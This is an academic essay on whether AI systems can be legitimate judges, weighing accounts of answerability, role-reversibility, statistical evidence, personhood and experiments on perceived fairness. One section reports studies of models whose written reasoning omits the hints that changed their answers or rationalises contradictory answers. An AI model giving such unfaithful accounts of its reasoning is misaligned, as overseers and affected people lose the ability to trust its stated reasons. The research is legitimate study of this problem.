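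Much of this argument concerns effects. Volokh could agree that unquestioned bad laws and judges who have forgotten how to judge are bad results, and we can stipulate that the two courthouses are equal in these respects too. The remaining claim is that handing over the decision is degrading in itself. This is more plausible about a whole people than about individuals. A judge who passes a difficult case to a better colleague does not degrade herself, and most citizens never judge anyone in court, yet their lives are no less dignified. But a people who never again judged one another would have given up part of governing themselves.

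### A judge who could have been the defendant

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue from the idea of self-government that whoever judges others in a liberal democracy should be liable to judgment in turn, a condition they call role-reversibility. The police could arrest a bail judge next year, for example, and another judge would then apply the same bail law to her. She and the defendant can therefore both see the hearing as citizens applying a law they have imposed on themselves, in which she happens to be deciding and he happens to be answering to it. A machine cannot take part in self-government in this way because no court can jail it.

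The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thinks litigants should be able to plead their case to someone who can grasp, on a visceral level, "the boredom and violence portended by a prison stay". Role-reversibility, however, strictly requires only that the judge be liable to jail, not that she understand it. The police could jail a sheltered judge tomorrow, even though she may have no idea what a cell is like. A former prisoner who has moved abroad and now decides cases over a video link may understand jail very well, but the local bail law will never apply to her.

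Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim that role-reversibility has intrinsic value, even if it makes decisions no more accurate. They also say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The remark is playful, but it follows from their view, which requires a judge to be a fellow subject of the law but not necessarily a human. This requirement may be too weak. A machine that courts could somehow punish would meet it, even if the machine decided every case by a formula, without considering anyone's reasons, and so could not answer for its judgments.

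In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end might be to stop a privileged class from imposing burdens it will never bear. Human judges could form such a class, so it matters that the law applies to them too. An automated bail system gains nothing from harsh bail laws. The people who commission it might, but the city can make sure that the system judges councillors and their children like everyone else. Citizens would then still live under rules they had imposed on themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need to explain why the judge, and not only the lawmaker, has to be someone who could have been the defendant.

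They also face a difficulty about what it means to say that a judge "could" be in the defendant's place. A judge with a good salary is very unlikely to burgle a house, and a male judge who tries a woman for illegally ending her pregnancy could never be tried for that himself. Role-reversibility is easy to achieve if it only requires that the same laws bind both judge and defendant, but then it does not seem worth much. It would be worth more if the judge had to run a real risk of standing where the defendant stands, but few judges run that risk.

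In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, which a humane legal system needs and which nobody can automate, even in principle. Mercy requires someone who had a reason to be harsh and chose not to be. If the lock on a cell breaks and the prisoner walks out, nobody has shown him mercy. In the equal-output comparison, the system releases everyone whom the judge would have released out of mercy, but those releases alone do not make it merciful.

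Mercy is a good candidate for something a human judge can give and current systems cannot. But it is a poor argument for role-reversibility, because people can show mercy without being open to judgment themselves. For centuries English kings pardoned condemned prisoners, although no ordinary court could try a king. Judges who can imagine themselves in the dock may well be merciful more often, but that would make role-reversibility valuable as a means to mercy rather than in itself.

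The idea helps explain why we might care more about keeping humans in some legal jobs than in others. Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, suggests that it may be intrinsically important to keep a human prosecutor, because American prosecutors can decline to bring charges and hardly anyone can review that decision. He thinks a machine could fully replace defence counsel. Both jobs take legal skill, but the prosecutor exercises public power over the defendant, while defence counsel works for the defendant.

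### The right decision for the wrong kind of reason

In his 2024 article on AI judges, Ebrahimi Afrouzi focuses on the basis of a decision, whoever makes it. He adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a Martian who knows all of physics and lives in a universe where physical laws determine everything. The Martian can work out exactly what ink a judge will put on the page from the positions of particles. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which predicts the same text from statistical patterns in earlier texts.

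Now a court gives the judge's job to these creatures. Each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, as the judge would have done. If Tom asks why, the Martian can tell him about particles, and the monster can tell him how often certain strings of letters follow others. Tom asked for a justification, but these answers give him only a cause or a correlation, not a reason why he *ought* to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that if a human judge gave such an answer, Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away without paying.

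Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets a low standard for a judge's reasons. They need not be good, as long as they are the kind of thing that could justify a decision. A judge who mechanically applies a rule, and says so, meets the standard. He also does not think that every prediction needs a rationale. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because her forecasts rest on correlations anyway. But he accepts that his argument counts against some existing practices, including that of judges in many jurisdictions who copy payment orders from software into their judgments.

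Volokh would ask what is wrong with a decision made from correlations if it comes with a good justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that in many cases the law does not settle on one right decision in advance. Several decisions might be defensible, and one becomes right partly because it came from a process we could defend beforehand. He thinks we can defend a process that decides from reasons, but not one that decides from correlations. Volokh could reply that the second process can also be defended beforehand, by its record of persuasive decisions. One can reject that defence only if one already believes that results are not enough to justify a process.

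The argument is weakest in its claim about machines. Ebrahimi Afrouzi maintains that every data-driven AI system, however advanced, decides by correlation, and would do so even if it were conscious and understood the law. He considers the objection that a human judge's decisions come from brain processes that are no more normative than correlations, and replies that her reasoning takes place at a higher level than her neurons. But someone could say the same of an AI system, which might work by correlation while applying rules and weighing considerations at a higher level. Whether any system does this is a further question, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi cannot settle by assuming that a system only ever predicts what people would decide.

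Even if Tasioulas is right about machines, a defendant who is judged for the right reasons may still get much less than Tasioulas wants for him. An anonymous official could read the defendant's file, decide on proper legal grounds, and post him a truthful explanation, while the law protected her identity and barred anyone from asking her anything further. The defendant would have no way to hold her to her reasons, even though they were of the right kind.

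### Calling the accused to answer

The British philosopher Antony Duff would find a criminal trial by such an official defective because it leaves out the defendant. In *Trials and Punishments* (1986) and later books, he treats the trial as a way to call a citizen to answer a charge, as well as to find out what happened. If the prosecution proves that the defendant committed the offence, the defendant must offer a defence or accept condemnation. The court addresses its verdict to him as someone who can understand it and might come to agree with it.

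Duff supports this view with the rule that courts do not try people who are unfit to plead. Suppose a man burgles a house while sane and then loses his mind. The evidence against him is overwhelming, and nothing he could tell his lawyer would change the verdict. On Duff's view, trying him would still be a travesty, because he can no longer answer the charge. If a trial were only a search for the truth, the court could go ahead even though he understood none of it.

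Duff is concerned with the defendant answering to the court, and Tasioulas with the judge answering to the defendant. Neither guarantees the other, since a teacher may demand an explanation from a pupil without owing him one. Still, calling a man to account requires someone who both asks for his defence and is prepared to change her mind if it is good. A recording that asked him how he pleaded and then played the verdict would therefore only imitate a trial.

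The most doubtful step is the one from this account of trials to the need for a human judge. On Duff's view, the defendant answers to his fellow citizens, and the court acts in their name. Citizens already summon people to court with machine-printed forms, and they might also adopt a system's verdict as their own. Duff could reply that a political community cannot consider a man's defence unless some of its members do. That seems right, but then the judge matters as the community's representative. Duff also holds that a community may lose its standing to call someone to account if it has treated him very unjustly, and an excellent judge would not restore that standing.

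On this account, the defendant has more reason to want a human judge at his trial than at his bail hearing, and the same follows from Tasioulas's point about censure.

### People like me

Another complaint, which many people would make first, is that the system considers people who resemble the defendant, whereas a judge considers the defendant himself. Susienka writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, goes further, arguing that predictive algorithms get their authority from facts about whole populations, and that courts which use them are changing what it is to be a person before the law in a way that is incompatible with individualised justice.

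The thought behind this complaint is that showing something is true of many people just like you is very different from showing that it is true of you. Chiao (2023) calls this the Powerful Intuition in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*. He examines it because he thinks it is the best basis for a general objection to algorithms in court, but he concludes that it is not decisive.

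Susienka defends the complaint by claiming that we can learn nothing about any individual case from a probability. Taken literally, this is false. A patient who learns that an operation kills one in three people with her condition has learned something important about her own prospects. Perhaps Susienka has in mind the theory that a probability is just a frequency in a long series of cases, so that a single case has no probability of its own. But a patient who accepts that theory must still decide whether to have the operation, and she would be foolish to ignore the frequency.

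Susienka could make a better point about which group to compare the defendant with. Men in their twenties, fathers, people charged with burglary, and people who live near the courthouse each have their own rate of missing court dates. The defendant belongs to all four groups, and it is not obvious which rate gives his risk.

Some figures that Chiao uses to explain diagnostic tests show how strange this can be. His test picks out 90 per cent of the people with a certain trait and correctly clears 80 per cent of those without it. Suppose the trait is that the person would abscond. If 100 out of 1,000 arrested people would abscond, the test flags 90 of them, along with 180 of the other 900, so a flag is right one time in three. If 300 out of the 1,000 would abscond, it flags 270 of them and 140 of the others, so a flag is right about two times in three. The risk that a flag indicates doubles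 if the police arrest the defendant in a county where more people abscond, even though nothing about him is different.

The defendant may reasonably resent that his risk, given the test's result, depends on who else the police have arrested. But if a judge's hunches about who will abscond are exactly as reliable as the test, his risk given that she distrusts him depends on those other arrests too.

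### Human judges generalise too

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that decisions which seem to concern only an individual also depend on generalisations. When an eyewitness says she saw Jones, we believe her because people are fairly good at recognising faces. If they were not, her testimony would be worthless, even though it is about Jones in particular.

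Chiao applies this to bail. In one of his examples, a judge defers to a tool that calculates risk from the defendant's age, sex and charge. In the other, a second judge considers these factors herself, along with the defendant's demeanour, record, employment and drug use. She relies on generalisations about drug users and the unemployed, just as the tool relies on generalisations about age, sex and charge. Chiao thinks the most obvious difference is that researchers have tested the tool's generalisations, while hers come from one person's experience.

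Suppose our judge releases the burglary defendant because he is a father and looked her in the eye when he promised to come back. She has applied two generalisations to him, that fathers tend to stay near their children and that people who look you in the eye tend to keep their promises. The second may well be false. He may still feel that she saw him as an individual.

In a 2011 article on statistical discrimination, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, including statistics. By this standard, a busy judge who looks only at the charge and the record does less to treat the defendant as an individual than a system that also considers his job, his daughter and his reasons for missing an earlier hearing.

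One can also accept Schauer's point and object to both. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, gives the example of judging a pilot's ability by his age because this is cheaper than testing him. He considers such shortcuts ethically problematic whether a person or an algorithm uses them, because they apply information about a group to an individual whom nobody has examined. He sees extra problems with algorithms, which often sort people into categories built from data about other groups. The public cannot debate those categories as it can debate an age limit for pilots. Publishing them would answer part of this objection without bringing back a human judge.

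People complained about human judges ignoring the particulars of a case before they made the same complaint about machines. Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice* quotes a passage from *Noise* about the American sentencing guidelines, which were meant to reduce the differences between judges' sentences. Many judges protested that the guidelines were deeply unfair because they prevented judges from considering the particulars of a case. The law professor Kate Stith and the judge José Cabranes wanted judgment that "takes account of the complexities of the individual case". The guidelines were rules applied by human judges, not predictions, so rules can provoke the same complaint as statistics.

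### Machines or statistics?

To see whether the complaint is about machines or statistics, we can vary one at a time. Suppose first that a judge looks up the defendant's age and charge in a printed table, reads off his risk, and jails him. He can still complain that she judged people like him rather than him, though no computer was involved. Now suppose that a program detains him if he has bought a bus ticket out of the state for tonight. The program relies on the generalisation that people who buy tickets tend to travel, but it responds to something he himself did. His complaint is much weaker here even though a machine decided, so the complaint is mainly about statistics.

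Whether statistical evidence is objectionable depends on what the court is trying to establish. In a standard example about guilt that Chiao discusses, all but one of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing distinguishes the innocent man from the rest. The probability that Jones, one of the prisoners, took part is 99 per cent, but most people would refuse to convict him on that basis, even if they would convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less often.

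According to Chiao, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain this refusal by saying that the statistical evidence would have been the same if Jones had been innocent, whereas the eyewitness would probably not have named him. They add that a prisoner who knows a court will convict him just for being in the yard has less reason to stay out of the fight. Chiao replies that the law is not the only reason people refrain from assault, and that a method of proof tracks the truth if it does well over many cases, even if it would fail in this one. Whoever is right, Jones would have as much to complain of if a human judge convicted him on the 99 per cent as if a machine did.

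Bail hearings are different because, as Chiao points out, the court needs to show only an elevated risk that the defendant will flee, not that he will. Statistics are an obvious way to assess that risk. If it is still unfair to jail a man because of what people like him tend to do, the unfairness is in jailing people for what they might do, and it is no less unfair when a judge makes the prediction herself.

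Insisting on individual proof can also harm the individual. Chiao cites *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a man on death row in Georgia presented statistics purporting to show that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed black victims. The US Supreme Court did not question the statistics, but it rejected his claim five to four because he had not shown that any official had discriminated against *him*. Justice Powell, writing for the Court, defended the "uniquely human judgments" that capital sentencing requires.

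Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. Human judges do not strictly do this, since they follow precedents and learn from experience. A human judge can still notice that a generalisation does not fit a particular defendant, perhaps because he missed his last hearing while he was in hospital. This is a real advantage over a crude system, but only in accuracy, and a better system with access to the hospital records could match it.

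The complaint is partly right, for a reason close to Tasioulas's objection to treating bail as mere prediction. A court that considered the defendant's daughter only as evidence that he will stay would treat him as a risk to be managed. The German Federal Constitutional Court has a principle against this, the object formula, which Orwat explains as forbidding the state to treat a human being as a mere object of its action. But we have already supposed that the system's decisions take proper account of the cost to the daughter. If the defendant still has a complaint, it must be that there is no person who weighed that cost and will stand by the decision to jail him anyway. That complaint is about recognition or answerability, and he would have it even if the system used no statistics.

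### Who could take the judge's place?

Suppose a judge comes from another planet. Unlike Ebrahimi Afrouzi's Martian, she decides cases by weighing legal reasons, and she stands by her decisions. She would satisfy Tasioulas and Ebrahimi Afrouzi. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would also want the bail law to apply to her, and Duff would want her to act for the defendant's fellow citizens, perhaps as one of them. Susienka would ask whether she is vulnerable as we are. Only Susienka's account seems to require a human judge, and it does so because of features such as compassion and self-consciousness, which the alien might have and a particular human judge might lack.

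The table gives each account's requirements for whoever decides the case.

| Account | A rational agent? | A human being? | A fellow citizen? | A person in a particular role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Yes, one who can commit to a decision | Only if no other being can make such commitments | No, but the law must guide the judge as well as the defendant | Yes, the one who decides this case |
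| Recognition | Yes, a moral agent | Yes, or a being with our kind of vulnerability | No, since a doctor owes it to a foreign patient | Usually, since roles such as judge and doctor create the duty |
| Role-reversibility | Not by itself | No, a robot that courts could prosecute would do | Yes, or at least someone subject to the same law | No, any citizen could serve |
| Right reasons | Yes, but only in the sense of deciding on the basis of norms | No | No | No, an anonymous official would do |
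| Calling to account | Yes, one who can consider the defence | Not in principle | Yes, or someone who acts for the citizens | Yes, someone with authority to try the accused |

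## Could an AI system be the fellow rational agent?

Most of these accounts, including Tasioulas's, do not require the judge to be human. Tasioulas requires a judge who can weigh reasons about ends, commit to a decision and answer for it. If this rational agency is what matters, an engineer might one day build a machine that has it, and a defendant would then have no complaint about being judged by that machine. This gives Tasioulas a reply to a critic who might say he guarantees his conclusion by defining what a defendant deserves as something that people can do and today's machines cannot.

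### Intelligence about means

Tasioulas excludes even very advanced machines, and he explains why by discussing Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes seriously the prospect of AI with general intelligence. Russell understands intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and the goals come from elsewhere. On this view, a highly intelligent system could have the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. It would find better and better ways to make them but never consider whether they are worth making, or whether it is wrong to melt down a hospital for the steel. Rational autonomy includes asking such questions. Tasioulas infers that even Russell's machines could not step back from the legal system, ask whether it deserves their allegiance, and commit to it.

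This inference relies heavily on Russell's definition of intelligence, which leaves out the choice of ends. But it doesn't follow from that definition that an intelligent system could not evaluate ends. We might define a good driver as someone who reaches her destination safely, and she could still be wise about where to go.

Tasioulas raises a related doubt in a footnote. Russell rejects objective values because he finds it hard to imagine a goal on which humans, iron-eating bacteria and every other species would agree. Tasioulas replies that objectivity does not require such agreement, and asks why a truly superintelligent system would fail to recognise the force of objective values. He means this as a problem for Russell, who fears that such a system would pursue its goal at our expense, but it is also a problem for Tasioulas. A machine would have at least the beginnings of rational autonomy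 if it recognised the defendant's daughter as a reason to release him and, because of reasons like that, gave up a goal its makers had set. So Tasioulas has excluded the machines Russell describes, but not every machine someone might build.

### The Martian judge

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's Martian, who predicts a judge's ruling from the positions of particles, helps distinguish being human from being a rational agent. In Dennett's original example, Martians see only particles when they look at Wall Street, yet they know days in advance the ink marks that will record closing share prices. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's Martian is far cleverer than any of us but cannot give Tom a reason to pay Chris.

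The Martian's rulings are defective because he uses his tables to work out what the judge would have written, instead of deciding from legal reasons. A human clerk who used the tables the same way would produce rulings with the same defect, even if she felt sorry for Tom. A Martian could avoid the defect by deciding from legal reasons himself. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also doubts that a judge has to belong to the community she judges, since colonial judges often did not.

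He also warns that being able to describe a computer system as weighing reasons does not show that it weighs them. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room to be warm and believes the room is cold, but this is no evidence that it wants or believes anything.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's case against all data-driven AI depends on a similar point about language. He argues that people are speaking metaphorically when they say a system decides, because it actually predicts what humans would regard as correct. His example is a system that removes hate speech from a website. Researchers trained one version on people's judgments about whether posts contained hate speech, and another on their judgments about whether posts broke a rule against it. The second version agreed more closely with human moderators, because people are less likely to say that someone has broken a rule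 than that a post has the feature the rule forbids. But both versions were predicting human judgments. He considers a machine that truly decides on the basis of norms to be as fictional as a magical creature.

His description fits the website but not all AI. AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, not by copying human games. Its moves were not predictions of what a grandmaster would do, and some surprised grandmasters. Developers also train language models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them in the same way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that chess has checkmate, but there is no automatic test for whether a bail decision is right. The reward would therefore have to come from human opinion, and the system would learn to satisfy that. This is a good reply, but human law students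 also learn by trying to satisfy their teachers, and we do not conclude that they can only predict what their teachers will say.

### Moral judgment without a life

Some philosophers argue that machines cannot make moral judgments at all. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. The first is that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules for a computer to follow. A soldier who knows every rule still has to see which facts matter in a situation the rules don't cover. That may take imagination, moral experience, or the ability to test principles against particular cases and revise both until they fit. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think machines cannot have these abilities.

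The objection that morality is hard to capture in written rules is strongest against systems whose programmers try to write those rules out. Language models learn from examples instead, so the objection doesn't show that they must lack moral sensitivity, though they may still lack it.

The second objection is that even a machine that always chose the right target would not choose it for the right reasons. Suppose a racist enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain race, but he kills only those whom the laws of war allow him to kill. We would still find it troubling to send him. Purves and colleagues think we should also be troubled by a sociopath who fights lawfully but to whom killing means nothing, and they compare the machine to him. The sociopath is a better comparison than the racist because the machine has no hatred, and its fault is that it does not take anything as a reason.

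They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to their objection, because it would choose whom to kill without having reasons. An ordinary landmine would not be, because it chooses nobody. They allow that the lives saved by the first mine could outweigh the objection. By the same logic, a city that decided bail by tossing a coin would escape the objection, yet the burglary defendant would be no better off with the coin than with the algorithm. His complaint is that nobody with reasons decided his case, and it matters little whether a machine "chose" instead.

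In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues from the nature of moral problems. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do all they can, the father will probably live another ten years in reduced health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice a panel of ethics experts would give, follows it, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks it is sensible to use an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, or to let a garage tell you what is wrong with your car. But he thinks Adam is being shallow, and that Adam remains responsible for what happens to his father.

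Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, concludes that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. Nobody else could make Adam's decision for him, although anyone could do Brian's sum. Sparrow still thinks moral problems have right answers, because otherwise Adam would have nothing to agonise over.

However, Adam would be just as shallow if he telephoned a panel of human experts and did whatever they told him. The example shows that he should make the decision himself, not that the app could never make a moral decision of its own. Bail decisions are also less personal than his. If a judge falls ill, a colleague takes her cases, and nobody objects that only she could decide them. But once a judge has taken a case, she is in Adam's position, because she cannot excuse a bad order by saying she followed an app. So the example supports the claim that judges must answer for their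 decisions, but it doesn't settle who can be a judge.

Sparrow also argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A widow who had to decide whether doctors should keep treating her husband can help Adam in a way that someone reciting an ethical theory cannot. The theory may strike him as "mere words". An app has had no life, so Sparrow thinks it could offer only "a shallow simulacrum of ethics". The argument may well apply to a judge's rebuke to a convicted burglar, which will carry more weight if she has struggled to live decently herself. It is less plausible for bail decisions, because a young judge with little experience of trouble can give the defendant a fair hearing even if she may lack the standing to advise him about his life.

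### An answer to the charge of rigging

Susienka considers the objection that her argument unfairly presumes that AI systems are not agents. She grants that many systems are agents in a rudimentary sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they can take responsibility for a decision. She sees no reason to presume that newer systems, which carry out a wider range of tasks with less human input, will become capable of self-reflection. She worries that people who have become attached to chatbots will be deceived into thinking that chatbots are capable of it. She adds that even if a system could be morally responsible for a decision, we would still have to ask whether to hand our responsibilities to an agent without the obligations that people have to one another.

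The first step puts the burden of proof on her critics. That is reasonable for a city considering a bail system now, which should not assume the system has abilities nobody has demonstrated. But having no reason to expect a machine to develop an ability does not show that it never could.

The second step would apply even to a perfect machine, but it makes the argument about membership in a community. A judge's special obligations to defendants begin when she takes office. If a machine could bear the moral weight of decisions and a city appointed it as a judge, it would seemingly acquire the same obligations. Susienka could answer that offices create such obligations only among people who are already vulnerable together and responsible for one another. The machine would then be unfit, however well it reasoned, because it is not one of us.

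### Reasons written before the answer

Tasioulas's complaints about explanation concern the learning systems of October 2021, when he gave the lecture behind his chapter. In some cases, he notes, one system made the decision and another produced the explanation afterwards. Since late 2024, developers have released language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These models produce text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. In the burglary case, a model might write that the charge is serious, that the defendant missed an earlier hearing because he was in hospital, and that his daughter depends on him, and then order his release.

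The written reasons can therefore be among the causes of the order. But Tasioulas also requires *sensitivity to the justification* to have helped bring about the decision. A judge who jails everyone from a certain street might write three pages of law before she signs the order, but those pages would not be why she signed it. Researchers can test whether a model resembles her by changing something in the question and seeing what happens to the answer and the stated reasons.

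*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether the reasoning a model writes out mentions what changed its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, its written reasoning mentioned the hint, on average, 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

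Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). For example, they asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The paper reports such rationalisation at rates of 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model therefore looks very unreliable on the test with hints but almost perfect on this one.

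One explanation is that a model can use a simple hint without writing about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to use, and the written reasoning then showed that the model had used them. This is only partly reassuring about courts. A complicated point of law may need several written steps, but a model could respond to a simple cue, such as a defendant's name or neighbourhood, and write only about his criminal record.

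These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and questions unlike bail hearings, so they do not measure how often a current model would mislead a defendant. They show that a sound argument written before the decision may not be the reason for it. They also show that researchers can test the causal requirement and that models can come closer to meeting it. If a model met it completely, Tasioulas would have to give up his complaint about explanation. He would still deny that the model was answerable, for the same reason he denies it of older programs that apply explicit rules.

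### Persons by nature or by agreement

Sceptics often argue that a machine could not be answerable unless it were conscious. They say that nobody can understand a reason, or be moved by it, without experiencing anything, so an unconscious system could only imitate deliberation. Companies are a possible counterexample, since a company can owe a customer an explanation although it feels nothing. But a company gives its explanation through conscious employees, so the example does not show that answerability could exist without any consciousness at all.

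In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), Francis Rhys Ward proposes three necessary conditions for personhood: agency, the ability to understand other minds, and self-awareness. He finds the evidence on whether language models meet them inconclusive. If he is right, the evidence does not justify confidence either way about whether machines are persons.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* rejects the search for such conditions. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems and can grant separately. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which is useful when the owner is out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognize it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Neither case required deciding whether the ship or the river was conscious.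 The paper suggests that courts could treat some AI systems similarly. A system that earned enough to pay for its own servers might keep running for years after its owner died, and a court could seize its funds if it did damage.

If a legislature used this method to make the bail system a legal person, the burglary defendant could sue it and perhaps win some money, but he would still have no judge who could answer to him. An entity can be open to sanctions without being answerable. A court can sell a ship for its value even though the ship can't explain why it hit the pier.

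A pragmatist may reply that commitment is also a status we confer. We hold adults but not four-year-olds to their promises, and where we draw the line is partly up to us. But we draw it where we do because adults can remember a promise, see what it rules out, and keep it when they would rather not. Passing a law cannot give a machine these abilities.

The pragmatic view helps to show what a machine would need. It requires a person to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A defendant's lawyer can challenge a judge on Friday about an order she signed on Monday, but it is unclear what the lawyer could challenge if a city runs a thousand copies of a model and the developer replaces the model in the spring. A system with a lasting memory and a record of its own decisions might solve that problem. It would also have to stand by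 an order under pressure, withdraw it when given a good reason, and not defend the opposite order just because the question was reworded. Engineers can try to build all of this. People will still disagree about whether the system is really committed to its decisions, but Tasioulas would then need to explain what more a commitment requires.

### A dilemma about who qualifies

An objection to machine judges based on rational agency does not explain why only humans should judge, since a Martian who decided cases for legal reasons would be a rational agent too. If only humans qualify, something else about them must matter. Tasioulas suggests one candidate, that a shared human nature helps people interpret one another, but a non-human who had lived among us for long enough might gain the same understanding. Shared vulnerability, or being subject to the same law, would be a stronger reason to exclude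 machines, but these are different values that an argument from rational autonomy does not establish.

If any rational agent qualifies, the objection to machines may be temporary. Tasioulas seems to accept this, because he limits his claim to AI as we know it and the kind Russell anticipates. This is the better option, and it weakens his position less than it may appear to. We would not let ten-year-olds decide bail, even though they will grow up, because a defendant needs a judge who can answer to him now. But a law that permanently reserved such decisions for humans would need some other justification.

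## Do people feel more respected when a human judges them?

Psychologists have long studied how people feel about being judged, at first only by human authorities. They found that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as whether they win, and proposed two explanations. One is that people want a say because it gives them some control over the result and a chance to correct mistakes. The other, which Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed, is that a fair hearing shows people that the authority takes them seriously as members of the community. In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley supported the second explanation by finding that a chance to speak made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to change the decision.

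Comparisons of humans with machines raise the same difficulty. People who say a human judge is fairer may feel that the judge would respect them more, but they may also expect the judge to be more accurate or more lenient. We can learn about respect from an experiment only to the extent that it rules out the other two explanations.

### The robot court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports the experiments closest to the burglary case. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read a story about John Smith, who wanted either a refund for a camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drug charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter after a teller died of a heart attack when he robbed a bank. John lost in every story. The experiments randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much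 each factor had counted. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate.

Readers rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and their ratings averaged 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.3 points, as did a decision that people could follow. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points in the camera case and 0.56 in the manslaughter sentencing. We would expect a larger gap for sentencing if people want a human judge mainly for public censure, but the difference between these two gaps was small enough to be chance.

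In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, who rated the human judge 0.58 points fairer than the algorithm. A hearing and an understandable decision again added about 0.3 points each, so an algorithm that offered both seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and take it as a sign that human judges have no irreducible advantage in perceived fairness.

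That conclusion is too strong. Tenants may find a noisy flat with a balcony as attractive as a quiet flat without one and still care about noise. When judge and algorithm offered the same safeguards, people still thought the judge fairer. In both experiments, a hearing before the human also added more than a hearing before the algorithm, where John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words (0.47 points against 0.13 in the first experiment, and 0.36 against 0.23 in the second), but neither difference was statistically significant.

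To find out what explained the gap, the researchers also asked readers how often the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had been able to make his case. They estimated that, in the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, beliefs about understanding for 12 per cent, and beliefs about the chance to speak for only 2 per cent.

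These figures suggest that people prefer the judge largely because they expect her to do the job better. Although the story described the algorithm as highly accurate, readers evidently thought it less accurate than the judge. But they rated accuracy after fairness, so some may have given the algorithm a lower accuracy rating because they already disliked it. The estimates also assume that no unmeasured attitude affects both ratings, an assumption that Chen and colleagues admit is strong and impossible to verify.

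John loses in every version, so the gap can't be due to a better outcome for him. Expected accuracy can explain a good part of it. Roughly 30 per cent is left over if we simply add up the four shares. That remainder could reflect a sense that the algorithm treats John with less respect, but it could also reflect something else, because nobody asked the readers about respect.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with 7,651 participants, added a human who reads an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. Overall, participants thought this procedure was as fair as one with a human alone, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation. Such a cursory review seems unlikely to make the decision much more accurate or to help the judge understand the defendant, so people seem to respond to the fact that a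 human has the last word. However, the experiments measured perceived fairness rather than respect, so they do not show what that fact means to people.

### Asking about dignity

In an early study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked about dignity more directly. They gave people stories in which a computer system refused someone a loan or a promotion, raised his car insurance premium, moved him off an overbooked flight, or froze his bank account. They tested whether different styles of explanation made such decisions seem more just. Style mattered only when the same person could compare several styles. In their comments, people complained that the decisions were arbitrary and undignified, and that they generalised from other people.

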